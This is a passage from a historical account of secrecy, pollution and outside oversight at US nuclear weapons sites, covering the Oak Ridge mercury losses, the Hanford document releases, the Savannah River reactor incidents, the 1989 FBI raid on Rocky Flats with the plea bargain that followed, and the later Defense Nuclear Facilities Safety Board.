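The release caused an outcry, and two House subcommittees held a hearing in Oak Ridge in July 1983. A state official, David McKinney, testified that DOE had led him to believe the plant had released no more than 200,000 pounds. That was close to the task force's eventual figure for the creek but less than a third of its figure for all known losses. Congress's investigators concluded that DOE had given other agencies incomplete and misleading information and had used national security to avoid dealing with the problem. Y-12's *Union Carbide's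 Last 20 Years in Oak Ridge* (2013) records that Union Carbide assigned 20 of its own employees to find the facts, none of whom had worked on the lithium programme.

A pilot survey in the 1980s found no dangerous levels of mercury in the hair and urine of residents and workers, but the worst exposures had come decades earlier. The state-appointed Oak Ridge Health Agreement Steering Panel judged in its final report, *Releases of Contaminants from Oak Ridge Facilities and Risks to Public Health* (1999), that the site's releases had probably harmed some people. Unborn children whose mothers often ate local fish in the 1950s and early 1960s were among those most at risk. The federal Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR) said it lacked the information to tell whether fish from those years had harmed anyone.

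### LEAF v. Hodel

In September 1983 two environmental groups, the Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation (LEAF) and the Natural Resources Defense Council, sued DOE over waste at Y-12. Tennessee joined on their side. DOE argued, as usual, that the Atomic Energy Act exempted its plants from RCRA. The Department of Justice made a more limited claim in an opinion written after the suit began. It thought DOE could justify exemptions from particular RCRA rules, mainly where compliance would expose Restricted Data, but found it hard to say more without specific facts.

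DOE lost in April 1984. Judge Robert Taylor (1984), in *Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation, Inc. v. Hodel*, relied heavily on the wording of RCRA, which gives way to the Atomic Energy Act only "to the extent" that the two are inconsistent. If Congress had wanted to exempt every site run under the Atomic Energy Act, it could simply have said so, and the clause about inconsistency would have had no work to do. The judge then answered DOE's three reasons for thinking that the two laws conflicted:

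- On state regulation, Taylor pointed out that Y-12 already obeyed state and local rules under other environmental laws, including the Clean Air Act, so such rules could not be inconsistent with running a weapons plant.
- On safety standards, he agreed that DOE had the power to set them but found nothing to show that the power was exclusive.
- On secrecy, he accepted that having to publish Restricted Data would be a real conflict, but DOE had to prove that RCRA required this and had offered only a bare assertion. A court could no more assume that RCRA would expose Restricted Data than that it would expose a private company's trade secrets. DOE could also have asked for the presidential exemption, and apparently it had not.

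The last answer undermined DOE's usual practices the most. Restricted Data stayed fully protected, but DOE had to identify the secret that a waste permit would reveal. DOE had run the plant without an RCRA permit, and more than 200 pipes discharged into the upper part of the creek without Clean Water Act permits.

The judge ordered DOE to apply for the missing permits "with all deliberate speed" but imposed no fine and no injunction, because Y-12 was essential to national defence and DOE had agreed to reduce the harm. His ruling left nuclear and radioactive materials to DOE but did not settle how to regulate mixtures, such as a solvent containing uranium. According to RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News, an environmental newsletter, a 1987 federal rule gave states and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) control over the hazardous chemicals in such mixtures, while the Atomic Energy Act continued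 to govern the radioactive part.

### The Hanford documents

The requests for Hanford's early records came from activists and journalists, many of them in Spokane, the largest city in eastern Washington. One group there, the Hanford Education Action League (HEAL), had formed in 1984. DOE's manager at Hanford, Michael Lawrence, released the 19,000 pages in February 1986. *Hanford Litigation Office records, approximately 1950-2015*, an Archives West guide to a set of legal papers, gives a larger count of about 40,000 documents and attributes their release to a Freedom of Information case. That count may include later batches, since CDC dates the releases to 1986 and 1987. DOE's Richland office released another 270,000 pages in 1994.

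Much of the 1986 material was technical reports from four decades of monitoring, and readers had to piece the story together themselves. They learned about the Green Run and about routine releases of iodine-131 in the 1940s, in quantities that nobody outside the plant had suspected. They also found measurements of contamination in the Columbia River. HEAL published the first version of Connor's study of Hanford's groundwater the same year.

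Health officials took the papers seriously. Glyn Caldwell, a cancer epidemiologist on the panel that CDC set up to review them, said he knew of no larger exposure of this sort than the one from Hanford's iodine in 1945. Allen Conklin of the state's radiation protection office told reporters that a release like that today would mean calling out the National Guard. By October 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988), federal researchers were investigating whether Hanford had contaminated as many as 20,000 people living nearby.

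Other events in 1986 also hurt Hanford's standing, so the papers' own effect on local opinion is hard to isolate. In April a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Ukraine. Hanford's N Reactor, like Chernobyl's, used graphite to slow neutrons and had no modern containment building. In May DOE put Hanford on a shortlist of three sites for the country's most radioactive waste, and in November more than four-fifths of Washington State voters backed a referendum challenging that choice. Opinion was more divided near the site, because Richland depended on Hanford for jobs and many residents rallied to defend it.

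Farming families downwind had been vaguely worried, and the papers gave them a specific grievance. A woman named Perkes lived in a house her husband had built on land the government had sold cheaply to Korean War veterans. "They brought us out here and they used us for guinea pigs," she told the Los Angeles Times (1990). Most of the iodine came from ordinary production, so the evidence does not support her fear that it had all been an experiment. She spoke in July 1990, the week DOE acknowledged that the doses had been large enough to cause significant illness. DOE had released the documents four years earlier, so people living nearby had had a long time to come up with their own explanations.

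The papers also gave people grounds to sue, which the AEC's insurance branch had worried about in the 1940s. Lawyers began bringing claims against DuPont and General Electric, which had operated the plants. The companies did not dispute the size of the releases, according to Archives West's *Roy Haber Hanford Nuclear Reservation Downwinders Case Collection, 1942-1997*. They argued that nobody could prove which illnesses the iodine had caused, and that they were not responsible in any case because the federal government had been in charge of safety.

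### Reactor incidents at Savannah River

On 30 September 1988, congressional committees led by Senator John Glenn of Ohio and Representative Mike Synar of Oklahoma held a joint hearing on the reactors at Savannah River. They released a 1985 memo in which an employee of DuPont, the site's contractor, listed 30 of the most significant reactor incidents between 1957 and 1985. In January 1960, for example, operators trying to restart a reactor let its power rise far faster than was safe. In late 1970, a rod used to start up a reactor melted and contaminated a room, and some 900 people took part in a clean-up that lasted about three months. No evidence has emerged that these incidents hurt anyone outside the plant.

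Safety officials at DOE headquarters said they had not known about the incidents either. DuPont replied within days that it had reported them to the government's office at the site. If so, secrecy had not deprived DOE as a whole of its own safety data, which would have been worse than withholding the data from the public. DOE then acknowledged that it and the AEC, not DuPont, were responsible for keeping the incidents from the public. Officials traced the silence to a habit from the Manhattan Project of treating news of any accident at a weapons plant as a threat to national security.

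So the government did know, at least locally. Even so, the safety staff in Washington in 1988 had quite possibly never heard of the incidents. The field office was responsible for production as well as safety, and reports could stop there. Even if officials in Washington had seen some of them in 1960, their successors had no public record in which to look them up.

That August, the P reactor did not start as predicted after a long shutdown. Tritium inside it had decayed into helium-3, which absorbs neutrons, and the operators had not allowed for this. They kept withdrawing control rods without understanding the problem, and a few days later the power rose unexpectedly. Headquarters safety staff thought the operators should have stopped at the first surprise, and DOE shut the reactor down. An official who knew about the 1960 restart would have had reason to suspect that this way of working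 was an old habit rather than one crew's mistake.

The reactor incidents came out while people were also learning about contamination and safety violations at almost every major DOE site. Physicians for Social Responsibility, a doctors' group that opposes nuclear weapons, quotes the department's admission that it had made weapons "without a real sensitivity for protecting the environment".

### How long disclosure took

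The table covers the main cases from before 1989, including some from Rocky Flats that became public earlier. Each delay starts at the event, except for the leaking drums, where it starts when plant staff certainly knew about the leak.

| Case | Date of event | Means of concealment | Date and route of disclosure | Delay in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hanford iodine releases | Mostly 1944–1947 | Classification of stack and operating data | February 1986, requests by activists | 38–41 |
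| Green Run | December 1949 | Classification | February 1986, same release | 36 |
| Oak Ridge mercury losses | Mostly 1953–1963 | Internal report; regulators told that the data were classified | May 1983, newspaper's records request | 20–30 |
| Savannah River reactor incidents | 1957–1985 | Reports kept within DuPont and the government | September 1988, congressional hearing | 3–31 |
| Contamination from the first Rocky Flats fire | September 1957 | False reassurance | After the fire of May 1969, questions from local scientists | About 12 |
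| Leaking drums at Rocky Flats | Known to staff by 1964 | Silence | Early 1970, independent soil samples | About 6 |
| National Academy of Sciences criticism of waste practices | 1966 | Refusal to publish an unclassified report | 1970, pressure from a senator | 4 |
| Leak from Hanford tank T-106 | Spring 1973 | None | 1973, AEC announcement | Under 1 |

These are only the cases that came out, so we can't infer from them how long a typical secret lasted. They do suggest that it mattered whether outsiders could collect their own evidence. Martell could do so at Rocky Flats, but nobody in 1986 could measure iodine that had decayed in the 1940s. The mercury was an intermediate case, because anyone could have tested the creek in 1960 but people outside the plant had little reason to think of mercury.

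### What the outside reviewers found

Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) had been criticizing DOE's supervision of its plants since the start of the decade. In 1981 they pointed out that the field offices that checked contractors' safety also had to meet production goals, and they called for stronger oversight by people without that conflict. In 1986 GAO reported contaminated groundwater at eight of the nine weapons sites it covered. In July 1988 it estimated that cleaning up and modernizing the complex would cost more than $100 billion. These reports were public, and GAO had identified the conflicting duties without a leak or a lawsuit.

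After Chernobyl, Energy Secretary John Herrington asked the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academies, to examine the reactors that made plutonium and tritium. *Safety Issues at the Defense Production Reactors* (1987) traced much of the trouble to an imbalance of knowledge between DOE and its contractors. DuPont and the other contractors had most of the experienced engineers, so DOE relied almost entirely on them to find safety problems and propose remedies. The department did not have enough technical staff to know when a contractor was wrong. The Council's committee also thought the arrangement had become ingrown, with few outsiders to challenge it.

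The reviewers doubted that the emergency cooling at Savannah River could cope at the power levels DuPont was using. If a reactor loses its coolant, the fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, and it can melt unless another supply of water reaches it quickly. DOE cut the power levels sharply while the review was still under way, after the reactors had run for decades. The weakness was not hidden from DuPont's or DOE's staff, who had full access to the design, but it took outside reviewers to get the power reduced.

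The committee mainly blamed self-regulation and weak expertise. Classification made it harder for outsiders to join the discussion, but declassifying all the reactor reports would not have given DOE the engineers it needed to understand them. The committee recommended a standing group of independent experts to review safety. In response, DOE set up an advisory committee that reported to the Energy Secretary and was led by John Ahearne, a former chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

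### Two reforms before the raid

Reform of the weapons complex had begun before the FBI raided Rocky Flats on 6 June 1989. Congress had already created an outside safety board, and DOE had signed an enforceable clean-up agreement at Hanford.

Glenn, who had been pressing DOE about a uranium plant in his home state, did not think that advisers appointed by the Energy Secretary were independent enough. In 1987 he introduced a bill for a separate safety board. Congress included a version of it in the annual defence authorization act, which President Reagan signed on 29 September 1988. The act created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), which advises DOE but cannot fine or license its sites. The hearing on the Savannah River memo took place the day after the signing, so the publicity about those 30 incidents cannot explain why the law passed. The reactor reviews and GAO's reports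 are better explanations. The board still had no members at the time of the raid, because the first ones did not take office until October 1989.

At Hanford the pressure came from the state and from environmental law. After DOE lost the Tennessee case, it could no longer plausibly tell Washington's Department of Ecology to stay out. The state had its own federally approved hazardous waste programme, and Hanford was plainly breaking the rules. Both sides had reasons to avoid court. A judge might have ordered DOE to meet impossible deadlines, and the state could have spent years litigating while the site kept leaking. DOE and the state negotiated through 1988, with EPA as the third party.

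DOE, EPA and the Department of Ecology signed the Tri-Party Agreement on 15 May 1989. It set out a clean-up lasting about 30 years, with more than a hundred dated milestones for investigating contaminated ground, dealing with the waste in the old tanks and bringing the working parts of the site into line with RCRA. Superfund, the federal law on old toxic sites, covered much of the rest. The state gained the right to enforce its part in court. The milestones were public, so anyone could look up what DOE had promised and whether it was late.

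## The Rocky Flats raid and prosecution, 1987 to 1993

Federal agents searched Rocky Flats for evidence of crimes three weeks after DOE signed the clean-up agreement for Hanford. Young (2026), in *Fifty for 150*, a series on Colorado's history, describes the search as the first FBI raid on another federal agency. Jon Lipsky of the FBI and William Smith of EPA had spent two years preparing the case against the plant, which they could not freely enter.

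### Building the case from outside

In 1986, Jim Stone, a former engineer at the plant, gave the FBI documents about Rockwell's practices, according to A People's Atlas of Nuclear Colorado. Much of the other evidence was in the files of Colorado's health department, where DOE and Rockwell had applied for a hazardous waste permit under RCRA. Their own paperwork indicated violations. Special Grand Jury 89-2 (1992), which later heard the evidence, reported that the FBI relied mainly on these filings to justify a search. State officials had the same filings but had not acted on them.

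The jurors' report is the most detailed account of how the plant handled its waste. But the jurors wrote it without the prosecutors' help, and both the prosecutors and the judge thought parts of it lacked evidence. Its claims therefore carry less weight than the offences Rockwell admitted.

Calhoun writes in *Wake-up Call*, a column in the Denver weekly Westword, that Lipsky and Smith told Mike Norton, the US Attorney for Colorado, in October 1988 that they wanted to raid the plant. Norton let them continue and approved flights over Building 771, which housed an incinerator. DOE had closed the building that month after three DOE inspectors entered without protective clothing because something covered the warning sign. On three nights in December, the FBI photographed the building from the air with infrared equipment, which records heat, and concluded that the incinerator was running.

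To get through the gate on 6 June 1989, the FBI told plant officials that its agents were coming to brief them about environmental terrorists. Lipsky then produced a search warrant. Sources disagree about how many agents took part:

- High Country News' *Secrecy never went away at Rocky Flats* puts the number at more than 70.
- The Los Angeles Times' *Aerial Photos Spotted Peril at A-Plant, Affidavit Shows*, from the week of the raid, gives 75.
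- AlterNet's *The Change Agent* (2005) gives 90.
- The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Weapons Plant Target of Federal Raid*, the paper's first report, has "nearly 100".

Some of the higher counts of agents may include those who searched DOE's Albuquerque office, which supervised the plant. Colorado's governor, Roy Romer, heard about the raid only that afternoon. DOE apparently knew beforehand, since AlterNet reports that the Justice Department had insisted on telling it.

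Attorney General Dick Thornburgh announced the same day that the investigation did not signal "any major new environmental safety or health concern". Three days later a magistrate unsealed Lipsky's 116-page affidavit, the sworn statement supporting the warrant. The *Rocky Mountain News* had challenged its secrecy, but Calhoun says Thornburgh ordered it unsealed. AlterNet says he wanted to reassure the public. Everyone under investigation could now read an outline of the case.

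### Certificates and bonuses

In November 1985, Rockwell and DOE certified that the plant met RCRA's groundwater monitoring rules. In one of his most serious allegations, Lipsky wrote that officials of both organizations knew at the time about serious contamination and had heard that the monitoring was inadequate. The jurors explained that the plant had built its wells to detect radioactivity, and that the wells could not show how far contaminated groundwater had spread. DOE's plant manager had signed the permit application in his first week on the job, without reading it.

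In July 1986 a DOE staff member warned an assistant secretary in a memo that the plant was violating the monitoring rules. Accounts of the affidavit quote a 1986 internal DOE memo, apparently the same one, that called some of the plant's waste facilities "patently illegal". According to the jurors, nobody at headquarters ordered the plant to fix its monitoring in the three years before the raid. Meanwhile Governor Romer, who had toured the plant twice, believed that past mistakes "had been cleared up".

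In May 1987 DOE also awarded Rockwell a performance bonus of $8.6 million, with high marks for health, safety and waste handling. Other DOE reviewers had found that Rockwell had significant problems controlling contamination and had given the department incomplete and erroneous reports. *DOE's Award Fees at Rocky Flats* (GAO, 1989) puts Rockwell's total bonuses for fiscal years 1986 to 1988 at $26.8 million, about 84% of the maximum possible. GAO found that DOE had played down safety and environmental problems and given more weight to production, and that headquarters did not review the grades.

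According to the jurors, Rockwell drafted a report on its own performance twice a year and recommended a bonus. They said DOE's plant manager adopted the draft with few changes and sent it on DOE letterhead to Albuquerque, where officials approved it. The jurors also claimed that DOE had left environmental compliance out of the grading criteria entirely. That is hard to reconcile with the high marks for waste handling, and GAO's more moderate finding is probably more accurate.

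### Soft concrete and green water

The plant had used shallow open ponds to evaporate liquid waste, which left a sludge containing radioactive material and hazardous chemicals. To empty one pond, Rockwell mixed the sludge with cement and poured the mixture, called pondcrete, into large plastic-lined cardboard boxes. The pondcrete was supposed to harden into blocks that DOE could bury at its Nevada test site. The plant made a similar product, saltcrete, from the salts left by other waste treatment. Between 1986 and June 1989 it made more than 17,000 blocks of pondcrete and saltcrete. A pondcrete block weighed 1,500 to 1,800 pounds.

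Many of the blocks never hardened. Rockwell discovered this in 1987 and added more cement, but the blocks still came out as soft as modelling clay. That year the Nevada site learned that pondcrete contained chemicals banned from land disposal, and the shipments stopped. Thousands of boxes accumulated on outdoor asphalt pads, stacked up to three high under tarpaulins. Rain and the weight of the upper blocks broke the lower boxes, and wind and water carried the contents towards the plant's drainage ponds. After the first spill, in May 1988, Rockwell asked DOE for money to build shelters, and DOE refused. The Los Angeles Times' *Showdown at Rocky Flats*, an account of the prosecution, reports testimony that a foreman had told a worker to cap soft blocks with concrete to fool inspectors. A DOE inspector who had reported leaks testified that the plant's manager put up a fence to keep him away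 from the blocks.

Other offences involved water. The plant's discharge permit let it release water directly into Walnut Creek from only one pond. It could also spray treated sewage water on fields if it followed good engineering practice. By the jurors' account, Rockwell sprayed an average of 68 million gallons, apparently per year, on 17 acres, enough to cover them about 12 feet deep. Much of the water ran off into creeks that fed two towns' drinking water reservoirs, and in winter Rockwell sprayed it onto ice. Some of the fields lay over old waste trenches, so the water also washed contamination into the ground. The jurors weren't always careful with numbers. They wrote that up to 35% of the water soaked in during the driest months, but also that Rockwell was spraying 72 times what the fields could absorb.

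The worst single incident began on 22 February 1989, when toxic chromic acid spilled in a building and drained into the sewage plant. It killed the bacteria that broke down the sewage. Operators saw green liquid coming in and did not know what it was. Rockwell sprayed it, along with partly treated sewage, onto frozen fields. According to the jurors, a DOE employee asked the company to stop until somebody had identified the liquid, but Rockwell continued. It waited until 28 February to tell the state and EPA. The jurors believed that Rockwell chose the fields because coloured water flowing straight into Broomfield's reservoir would have attracted publicity.

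### The incinerator

One allegation about the incinerator in Building 771 is that the plant burned hazardous waste there for years without an RCRA permit. Another, easily confused with the first, is that it secretly did so at night while the building was supposed to be closed.

There is strong evidence that the plant burned waste without a permit for years. DOE argued that the incinerator was used to recover plutonium. Burning contaminated material reduced its volume by up to 90%, and the plant could then extract plutonium from the ash. If the ash was a raw material rather than waste, RCRA arguably did not apply. But the prosecutors concluded that the plant had not recovered any plutonium this way since at least 1980, and that DOE and Rockwell opposed regulation because the incinerator could not meet the legal standards. The prosecutors agreed that the plant had treated hazardous waste in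 the incinerator, but they brought no charge because DOE had "endorsed and directed" the practice at a broad institutional level.

The claim of "midnight burning" is much weaker. It rested largely on the infrared flights, which could detect heat from a building but not identify its source. An expert told the Justice Department that he expected the source to be the building's heating system, according to Rocky Flats Facts' *Suspicions Confirmed*, a page by a former insider who defends the plant. After years of investigation, the prosecutors concluded that nobody had run the incinerator in violation of the shutdown order. Hassler (1994), in *Congressional Oversight of Federal Environmental Prosecutions*, reports that Lipsky disagreed but that the lead Denver prosecutor, the lead environmental crimes attorney from Washington and the lead EPA agent all accepted this conclusion. Hassler had worked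 on the case and was defending his former colleagues, but he interviewed them and cites the court filings.

When congressional investigators asked Lipsky about DOE's part in the alleged burning, he said grand jury secrecy rules prevented him from answering. Outsiders therefore cannot assess any further evidence he may have had.

The table shows what became of the main allegations.

| Allegation | Outcome |
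| --- | --- |
| Illegal storage of pondcrete | Rockwell pleaded guilty |
| Treating and storing liquid waste in a pond that was officially closed | Rockwell pleaded guilty |
| Illegal storage of sludge from vacuum filters | Rockwell pleaded guilty |
| Chromic acid spill, runoff from spraying, and illegal discharges from ponds and the sewage plant | Rockwell pleaded guilty |
| Burning hazardous waste without a permit | Prosecutors agreed that it happened but did not charge anyone |
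| Secret burning during the shutdown | Prosecutors rejected it; Lipsky and a House subcommittee did not |
| False certification of groundwater monitoring | No charge |
| Storing plutonium-bearing residues without a permit | No criminal charge; a judge ruled against DOE in a civil suit in 1991 |

The Sierra Club brought the civil suit. In 1991 the court held that DOE had broken RCRA and had to obtain a permit for the residues, according to Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the ruling, *Sierra Club v. Department of Energy* (1991).

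### The plea bargain and the grand jury

On 1 August 1989, Judge Sherman Finesilver swore in 23 people as a special grand jury. A grand jury decides whether there is enough evidence to charge someone with a crime, and meets in secret without defence lawyers. For two years the jurors spent a week of every month in Denver. Ken Fimberg, the lead prosecutor, brought them 110 witnesses and more than 2,000 exhibits.

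By August 1991 the grand jurors wanted to indict five Rockwell managers, three DOE managers, Rockwell itself and EG&G, which had replaced Rockwell at the plant. They also wanted to publish a report criticizing DOE and the regulators. They did not know that the prosecutors had been negotiating a plea bargain for nine months. In November, Norton and Fimberg told them about the negotiations and said that the Justice Department would not allow a report. Barry Hartman, who ran the department's environment division, argued that the law authorized such reports only on organized crime. Fimberg had fought for a report inside the department because he believed the department had agreed to one when it approved a special grand jury.

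The jurors wrote the report anyway, on one juror's computer, and 19 of them signed it in February 1992. They also drafted indictments, but Norton would not sign them, and an indictment has no effect without a prosecutor's signature. In March he asked the jurors to endorse the prosecutors' account of the case instead, and they voted 8 to 7 against it.

Rockwell pleaded guilty on 26 March to five hazardous waste felonies and five misdemeanours under the Clean Water Act. It agreed to pay $18.5 million. According to Hassler, $16.5 million went to the federal government and $2 million to Colorado. The fine was the largest for hazardous waste up to that time. No individual faced charges.

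The prosecutors had several reasons for settling. Few plant employees had cooperated, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel of Congress Criticizes Deal With Bomb Plant*. The law also did not cover some of the conduct. Congress had exempted DOE from the usual workplace safety regulations, so the prosecutors could not use their evidence of danger to workers. They told the jurors that, under a Supreme Court ruling, the Clean Water Act did not cover radioactive discharges into rivers. No site in the country had a permit to store certain mixed wastes permanently, so the plant could not operate without breaking RCRA, yet Congress had kept funding it. Above all, Rockwell's managers could say that they had done what DOE told them to do. Fimberg asked the congressional investigators, "How do you indict a culture?" He thought it unfair to convict people for following the practice of the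 whole institution.

The jurors rejected the idea that officials could excuse themselves by citing bad legal advice or by leaving compliance to the contractor. Their foreman, a rancher named Wes McKinley, pointed out that the government prosecuted small businesses for environmental crimes, and that the judge had told the jurors no one was above the law. In their report they named DOE as an unindicted co-conspirator because they could not indict a federal agency.

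A jury probably would not have convicted a mid-level manager for burning waste in an incinerator that DOE had told him to use. DOE's instructions are a much weaker excuse for someone who signed a false certificate, and Edith Holleman, the lawyer who led the congressional staff's questioning, thought that false statements would have been the better charge. Norton insisted that the government had not given up any individual indictments to get the plea bargain. Fimberg later conceded that without the settlement the prosecutors "would have wrestled further" with whether to indict individuals.

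### The sealed report and the congressional inquiry

Judge Finesilver sealed the jurors' report, and in September 1992 he said that the evidence did not support it and that it did not meet the statute's requirements. Five days later Westword printed leaked excerpts. The judge called for an investigation of the leak, and in December the Justice Department told the jurors that they were under investigation. A month later the judge released an edited version of the report with the government's comments. This version did not describe any spectacular hidden crime. Even Holleman, who sympathized with the jurors, thought that their original was unfit to publish.

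A House subcommittee under Howard Wolpe of Michigan had opened an inquiry into the settlement by then. It held eight days of closed hearings in September 1992 and obtained internal Justice Department documents after threatening officials with contempt of Congress. The Los Angeles Times' *Justice Dept. Blasted for Curbs on Nuclear Plant Report* (1993) summarizes the subcommittee's findings, released that January. Wolpe's staff found that prosecutors had decided not to seek felony charges against individuals as a condition of settling. The deal also prevented other state and federal agencies from suing Rockwell, a concession potentially worth millions of dollars. The fine was about $4 million less than Rockwell had earned at the plant between 1987 and 1989, according to The Christian Science Monitor, so the prospect of such a penalty would have done little to deter a company.

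The subcommittee made at least one serious mistake when it blamed the modest fine on officials in Washington who, it said, placed little value on environmental crimes. It cited attorneys there who would have accepted between $1 million and $6 million, but Hassler showed that the attorney with the $1 million figure worked in Denver. The other Denver attorney wanted more than $20 million, and the two in Washington would have accepted $4 million and $6 million. These disagreements look more like ordinary uncertainty about a difficult case than interference. But Hassler's correction doesn't affect the criticism that Washington stopped the prosecutors from helping the jurors with their report.

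In a 1994 rebuttal, the Justice Department admitted that the case "was not handled perfectly" but denied any improper political influence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Justice Dept. Replies to Criticism of Its Role in Rocky Flats*. Lipsky never accepted the denial. In 2005, just after retiring, he said that the FBI had stopped him from talking about Rocky Flats and had transferred him to Los Angeles as punishment for testifying to Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Weapons Site Still Unsafe, Says Ex-FBI Agent*.

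### Why it took so long to catch

Much of this went on for years before the FBI arrived, since Rockwell had run Rocky Flats from 1975 and RCRA's permit rules took effect in 1980. Classification in the strict sense explains little of the delay. The pondcrete sat outdoors, and the spraying left "ice castles" around the sprinklers in winter. On the day of the raid, the Justice Department said agents could search for waste without endangering national security, because they did not need to examine the sensitive manufacturing processes. DOE could have let environmental inspectors in on the same terms.

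DOE used secrecy as a reason to keep EPA and state inspectors out. By the jurors' account, from January 1985 it refused nearly every request by EPA or the state to inspect the plant, citing national security or lack of jurisdiction. EPA's regional director, quoted in Deseret News' *FBI spies report illegal burning and dumping at Rocky Flats*, said his agency had tried for years to gain authority over the incinerator building. DOE held that anything involving plutonium was secret. It may have had a legitimate concern about the stored residues, since a full count of the drums could have helped an outsider estimate how much plutonium the plant held. But DOE also refused to say how long it had stored the residues or which chemicals they contained, neither of which would obviously help an enemy.

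Regulators neglected information they already had, so better access alone would not have been enough. Rockwell told the state about the pondcrete pads in a December 1987 permit filing, but the responsible official did not notice until a container leaked five months later. EPA learned in the summer of 1988 that Rockwell was spraying water over buried waste, but took 18 months to ask whether this was legal.

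Legal doubt made this passivity easier. After losing the Oak Ridge case in 1984, DOE relied on its claim that mixtures of radioactive and chemical waste were exempt. It dropped that claim for some mixtures in 1986, then in 1987 claimed an exemption for residues from which it might one day recover plutonium. Judge Lewis Babcock rejected the residue claim in 1990. Each new argument let DOE put off compliance for a few more years. EPA also believed that it could not take another federal agency to court. Its regional supervisor for RCRA told the jurors that EPA would have sought fines and a court order much sooner against a private company. The only earlier federal penalty at the plant that Hassler mentions was $47,500 for mishandling transformers.

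None of these obstacles applied to DOE. Its staff had clearances and could go anywhere in the plant, and nobody disputed its authority over Rockwell. It had also received warnings. But when the new plant manager arrived in 1985, only two of DOE's roughly 55 employees there worked on environment and safety, both part-time. DOE depended on Rockwell for nearly all its environmental information, as it depended on DuPont at Savannah River. Storing the waste properly would have cost money, and the plant could not stop generating waste without stopping production. The most likely explanation is that DOE did not want to find violations it would then have had to fix.

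The FBI could enter Rocky Flats without DOE's permission, but it needed a US Attorney willing to take on another part of the government, and that was unusual. One prosecutor told Wolpe's staff that DOE had 16 other facilities, at least two of them in his opinion worse than Rocky Flats, and that Norton was the only US Attorney who had been prepared to act.

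## Outside oversight of the weapons sites, 1989 to 2026

On 27 June 1989, three weeks after the raid on Rocky Flats, Energy Secretary James Watkins announced a ten-point plan to make DOE obey environmental and safety law. Watkins, a retired admiral from the Navy's nuclear submarine force, had run DOE for less than four months. He admitted that the department had put production ahead of safety and said he was not proud of what he had found.

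He promised that at least 51% of a contractor's award fee, the kind of bonus Rockwell had received, would depend on its environmental, safety and health record. He also promised that DOE would let state officials monitor pollution at its sites and would help pay for their work. In 1990 DOE handed most long-term research on the health of its workers and neighbours to the Department of Health and Human Services, because few people trusted studies that DOE controlled.

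Watkins also sent out inspection groups called Tiger Teams, made up of DOE staff and outside specialists who did not work for the site they were inspecting. Between 1989 and 1992 the teams went to 35 sites and found thousands of violations and weaknesses. The teams answered to Watkins, not to the site managers, and the public could read their reports. Laboratory scientists complained that the teams treated trivial lapses much like serious hazards. A bigger problem was that no law required the inspections, and they ended with Watkins's term.

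### How the safety board works

Congress created the DNFSB, a safety board independent of the Energy Secretary, in 1988. Its first chairman, John Conway, had once run the staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, so he knew the weapons programme from the inside.

According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), the board is the only federal agency that independently oversees DOE's protection of public health and safety at about 100 defence nuclear facilities. It has seats for five experts in nuclear safety, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms. No more than three members may belong to the same party. The board has about 110 staff, roughly two-thirds of them in technical jobs. It has no authority over the Navy's reactors or the transport of nuclear weapons.

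The board's technical staff hold security clearances, so DOE can show them classified work without making it public. By law the Secretary must give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information it considers necessary. The Secretary may refuse anyone who lacks the right clearance or does not need access for the job.

Resident inspectors work at five of the sites, including Hanford, Savannah River and Los Alamos, and write weekly reports. Other engineers write monthly reports on the sites without resident inspectors. The board publishes both on its website, including details that nobody outside the government could have looked up about Rocky Flats in 1985. For example, DNFSB (2026) reported that the contractor at the Nevada site had delayed a safety check on a new building because of design and procurement problems.

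The board often raises a problem in a letter to DOE, and it can require a written report or a briefing in reply. For more serious problems it can make a formal recommendation, which follows a set procedure:

1. The board sends the Secretary a draft for comment.
2. It publishes the final recommendation, apart from any classified parts, and invites comments from the public.
3. The Secretary accepts or rejects it in writing, normally within 45 days, and publishes the answer.
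4. If the Secretary accepts, DOE writes a plan and has a year to carry it out. If it needs longer, it has to explain the delay to Congress.

If the board thinks a danger is imminent or severe, it also sends its recommendation to the President. The board cannot fine DOE, license a plant or shut one down. Its influence depends on the Secretary not wanting to publicly reject safety advice from experts.

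### Two recommendations from 2019

Workers at the Pantex plant in Texas assemble nuclear weapons and take them apart. DOE's safety regulations require the plant to list possible accidents and show how it would prevent or limit each one. In February 2019 the board told the Secretary that Pantex had not done this for some dangerous scenarios, including one in which a technician trips and falls onto a weapon. The plant and DOE's local office had known about some of the gaps for years without closing them.

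DOE accepted the recommendation. In its annual report to Congress, the Department of Energy (2026) records that it briefed the board in December 2024 on how well the fixes had worked, and that the board closed the matter on 30 January 2025. The process took nearly six years, but the board, an outside body, had found a hazard inside a highly classified plant, told the public about it without revealing any weapon design, and kept asking until DOE dealt with it.

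The board's other recommendation that year concerned the buildings at Savannah River where workers handle tritium. The board thought a major accident, such as a fire after an earthquake, could give nearby workers very high doses of radiation. DOE rejected the recommendation, and the board could not overrule it. In 2023 the board instead asked for annual reports on DOE's own planned upgrades. DOE did not deliver the report due in April 2026.

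The board can also help people inside the complex who are already trying to raise an alarm. In 2010 and 2011 its technical staff confirmed whistleblowers' warnings about a plant being built at Hanford to treat the tank waste. Malone reports in *Nuclear weapons safety oversight in decline with Trump, Biden inaction* that the board's intervention led to changes in the design. The contractors later paid $125 million to settle government claims, which they denied, that they had used defective equipment and illegally lobbied against federal oversight.

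### The power to fine DOE

States were meanwhile trying to enforce environmental law at the weapons sites. Ohio had sued DOE, seeking fines for past violations of RCRA and the Clean Water Act at the Fernald plant near Cincinnati, which processed uranium and had contaminated nearby wells. In April 1992, the Supreme Court ruled in *Department of Energy v. Ohio* that the state could not impose those fines. The federal government is immune from such penalties unless Congress clearly gives up the immunity, and the majority did not think Congress had done so. A state could still get a court order against DOE and seek fines if DOE disobeyed it, but DOE faced no fines for violations before the order.

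Congress changed this within six months by passing the Federal Facility Compliance Act of October 1992, which let states and EPA fine federal agencies for breaking hazardous waste law. EPA could also issue orders to another agency much as it did to a private company, a power it had thought it lacked at Rocky Flats. The act also required DOE to list its mixtures of radioactive and chemical waste at each site and get the state or EPA to approve a plan for treating them.

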